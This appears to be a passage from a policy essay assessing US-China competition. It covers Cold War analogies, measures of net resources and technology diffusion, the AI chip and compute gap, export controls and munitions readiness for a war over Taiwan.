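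Melvyn Leffler of the University of Virginia wrote in *The Atlantic* in 2019 that confusing China with the Soviet Union is dangerous. In his view, the Cold War grew out of the conditions of 1945, when Germany and Japan lay in ruins, communist parties had wide support in Europe and the colonial empires were breaking up. American leaders feared that Moscow would exploit the situation, and he sees nothing comparable today. His objection mainly concerns how the Cold War began, so the thesis about economic strength, which is about how prolonged rivalries end, could still hold.

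Hal Brands and John Lewis Gaddis defended a limited version of the comparison in *Foreign Affairs* in 2021. They distinguished the Cold War, a particular contest that has ended, from a cold war, meaning any long rivalry that stops short of direct fighting. They thought the United States and China were already in a cold war and could learn from the Cold War. Their version needs less evidence than the base thesis, because a country can learn patience and caution from a cold war even when its rival has the larger economy. Brands is listed as an adviser in SCSP's report.

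### Net resources

Michael Beckley, a political scientist at Tufts University, argued in 2018 that total output exaggerates the power of populous countries. Much of what they produce goes on feeding, policing and caring for their own people, and only the remainder is available for use against a rival. Qing China probably had a larger economy than Britain when it lost the First Opium War in 1842. As a rough measure of net resources, Beckley multiplies a country's output by its output per head. Compared with the United States, a rival then scores:

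relative net resources = relative output × relative output per head

China scores about 0.42 (1.3 × 0.32) at purchasing-power prices and about 0.10 at market rates. The United States is well ahead on both, which supports Beckley's view that it remains much the stronger of the two. But the Soviet Union scored only about 0.12 in 1989, using Maddison's income figures. Those figures are also in purchasing-power prices, so the fair comparison is with China's 0.42, and by this measure China is more than three times as strong a rival as the Soviet Union was.

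The Soviet score also shows a weakness in Beckley's measure. The Soviet Union had an eighth of America's net resources but matched it in nuclear weapons for two decades, because its government was willing to bear such a heavy defence burden. The measure is a better guide to what a state can comfortably spend than to what a determined government can extract.

### Invention and diffusion

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks analysts pay too much attention to who invents a technology first. His theory concerns general purpose technologies, such as electricity or AI, which can raise productivity in many sectors. As he summarises it in the China Leadership Monitor, the states that became technological leaders were better than their rivals at adopting these technologies widely.

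*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reviews the historical evidence in Ding's book. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemical invention, but the United States gained more by spreading machine tools and basic chemical processes through its industries. In the 1980s Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics, while American businesses made wider use of computers. Ding credits training systems that produced many ordinary engineers as well as a few brilliant ones.

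In *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power*, Ding (2024) used the theory to reassess China's rise. A country has a diffusion deficit when it is much better at inventing technologies than at adopting them. The Soviet Union of 1950–70 is his main historical example in a shorter version, the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024). By 1970 it spent a larger share of its output on research than any other country and produced about twice as many science PhDs as the United States. In one comparison of several countries across nine fields of technology, it ranked first at pioneering innovations and last at spreading them. American observers who counted satellites and scientists overestimated the Soviet Union.

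Ding thinks they are making the same mistake about China. He cites an international index of digital access and use that ranked the United States 16th and China 83rd. He also counted the universities able to train ordinary AI engineers, which he defined as those with at least one researcher who had published at least one paper at a leading AI conference. In 2020–21 the United States had 159 and China had 29.

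The evidence for the parallel is weaker for China than for the Soviet Union. Ding lists industrial robots among the technologies that Chinese firms have been slow to adopt, but Chinese factories installed about 295,000 of them in 2024, more than the rest of the world combined, according to the International Federation of Robotics. American factories installed about 34,000. China has many more factory workers than the United States, so these figures don't prove that it uses more robots per worker, but they hardly suggest Soviet-style neglect. The university count doesn't measure how many engineers each university trains, and the data are now five years old.

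SCSP cites Ding twice, once for the claim that leadership comes from a country's ability to deploy and commercialise technology, and once for the need for a skilled workforce. Its proposals for broadband, technical education and worker retraining follow from his theory, but its list of "must-win" competitions does not. SCSP wants the United States to win in AI, computing, networks, biotechnology, energy and manufacturing, and it describes the rivalry as a quest for "dominant market share", which is close to the theory of leading sectors that Ding rejects. SCSP also includes 3D printing and blockchain in its plans for manufacturing and networks, though a study Ding cites, based on job advertisements, found that machine learning was a better candidate than either for becoming a general-purpose technology.

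The two also disagree about urgency. SCSP expected the contest to reach a critical point between 2025 and 2030, whereas Ding argues that a new technology may take decades to raise productivity. He concludes that Washington should worry less about China overtaking the United States and more about how China might behave in a prolonged slowdown. Ding's theory does not address one reason for SCSP's list, which is that a country can be very good at spreading technology and still depend on a rival for magnets or batteries.

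Daniel Drezner of Tufts objects that the theory works better in hindsight, because governments can't be sure which technologies are general purpose until they have spread. He also says Ding offers little on the political choices involved in spreading them. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen of the University of California, Irvine, ask whether AI might break the pattern by replacing the workers on whom diffusion has depended. If it does, a shortage of engineers would matter less and a shortage of computing capacity would matter more.

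### The 2022 judgements and AI

SCSP judged in 2022 that China led in 5G, commercial drones, hypersonic weapons and lithium batteries. It judged that the United States had modest leads in biotechnology, quantum computing, commercial space and cloud computing, and warned that these could disappear. China still dominates the production of batteries and small drones. The American lead in space has grown. SpaceX alone launched about 165 Falcon rockets in 2025, while China made roughly 90 orbital launches. The American lead in biotechnology has shrunk, and large Western drug companies now license many of their new compounds from Chinese firms.

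SCSP saw a small American lead in AI, with China catching up quickly in everything from chips to applications. That assessment has held up well for models. In late 2026 the strongest public models are American, and the best Chinese ones are some months behind. But SCSP was wrong about computing capacity, where the American lead is very large.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI, measures China's gap in AI computing by comparing Huawei, the country's leading designer of AI chips, with the American company Nvidia. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory to receive data as fast as they can process it. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory of this kind as Huawei and gets nearly three times as much computing out of each gigabyte, which gives it roughly 200 times Huawei's total computing output. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead in memory to narrow to 11 times by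 2028 but its lead in computing per gigabyte to widen to nine times, which would still leave it about 100 times ahead overall. Huawei plans to improve its chips by stacking their circuits vertically, but the first chip built this way is not due until 2030. Electricity is not the obstacle, since China generates more than twice as much as the United States, but its huge industrial base does not yet supply enough high-bandwidth memory, the component it most needs.

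Software adds to the problem. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training. Chinese models are nevertheless only months behind, which suggests that chip output alone is a poor measure of AI capability. Chinese laboratories also use imported chips, rent computing abroad and learn from published research.

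American policy accounts for part of the gap. In October 2022, a month after SCSP published its report, Washington restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. In December 2025, President Donald Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues against such sales on the grounds that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than its own factories could supply until at least 2028. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. The preference that Epoch AI describes gives him some support, but Beijing discouraged companies from buying an earlier Nvidia chip in 2025 and is paying for domestic replacements. Selling more chips would therefore help China now to preserve a dependence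 that Beijing is trying to end.

Chip controls are more likely to slow China's AI developers than its whole economy, much as CoCom hurt Soviet computing without causing the general Soviet slowdown. The controls may also matter less if China aims to use AI widely rather than build the most advanced system. Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, told a committee of the House of Representatives that Chinese policymakers want to put AI to practical use and are not pursuing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most tasks. In August 2025 the Chinese government set a target of 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and smart devices in key sectors by 2027. This is close to what Ding would recommend, but a target is not evidence of use, and good comparisons of how far Chinese and American firms use AI are scarce.

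### A war over Taiwan

All these comparisons assume that the rivalry will last long enough for economic strength to matter. A Chinese attack on Taiwan might not leave that much time. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Out of Ammo* (2026), by Rush Doshi and four co-authors, argues that the United States lacks both enough weapons to counter China's growing arsenal and the factories to make them in quantity. The United States used up many of its air defence interceptors and precision-guided munitions in its war alongside Israel against Iran, and industry will need years to replace them. Doshi and his co-authors believe China's leaders want to be able to take Taiwan by 2027.

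American output is many times Iran's, yet a war with Iran depleted American munitions stocks. National output indicates what a country could eventually produce, but making a missile requires a particular production line, trained workers and parts that may have only one supplier. Doshi and his colleagues say that submarines, fighter jets and advanced missiles cannot arrive in sufficient numbers within two years, whatever reforms Congress passes. They recommend using money Congress has already approved to buy large numbers of cheap drones, sensors and similar weapons that factories can make quickly. This remedy still relies on industry, so they disagree with the base thesis more about timing than about the value of industry.

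A war would also threaten the American lead in AI. SCSP reported in 2022 that Taiwan made 92 per cent of the world's most advanced chips, and Nvidia still depends heavily on factories there. TSMC's plant in Arizona, which the CHIPS and Science Act subsidises, could replace only part of that supply.

If Taiwan held out and neither side used nuclear weapons, a longer war would draw on both sides' industry. China builds more than half of the world's merchant shipping by tonnage and the United States about 0.1 per cent, so China could replace lost ships much faster. But China is a net importer of food and energy, and the US Navy could try to cut off its oil imports by sea. The United States could also turn to South Korea and Japan, the next two largest shipbuilders, if their governments agreed to help, though their shipyards are within range of Chinese missiles.
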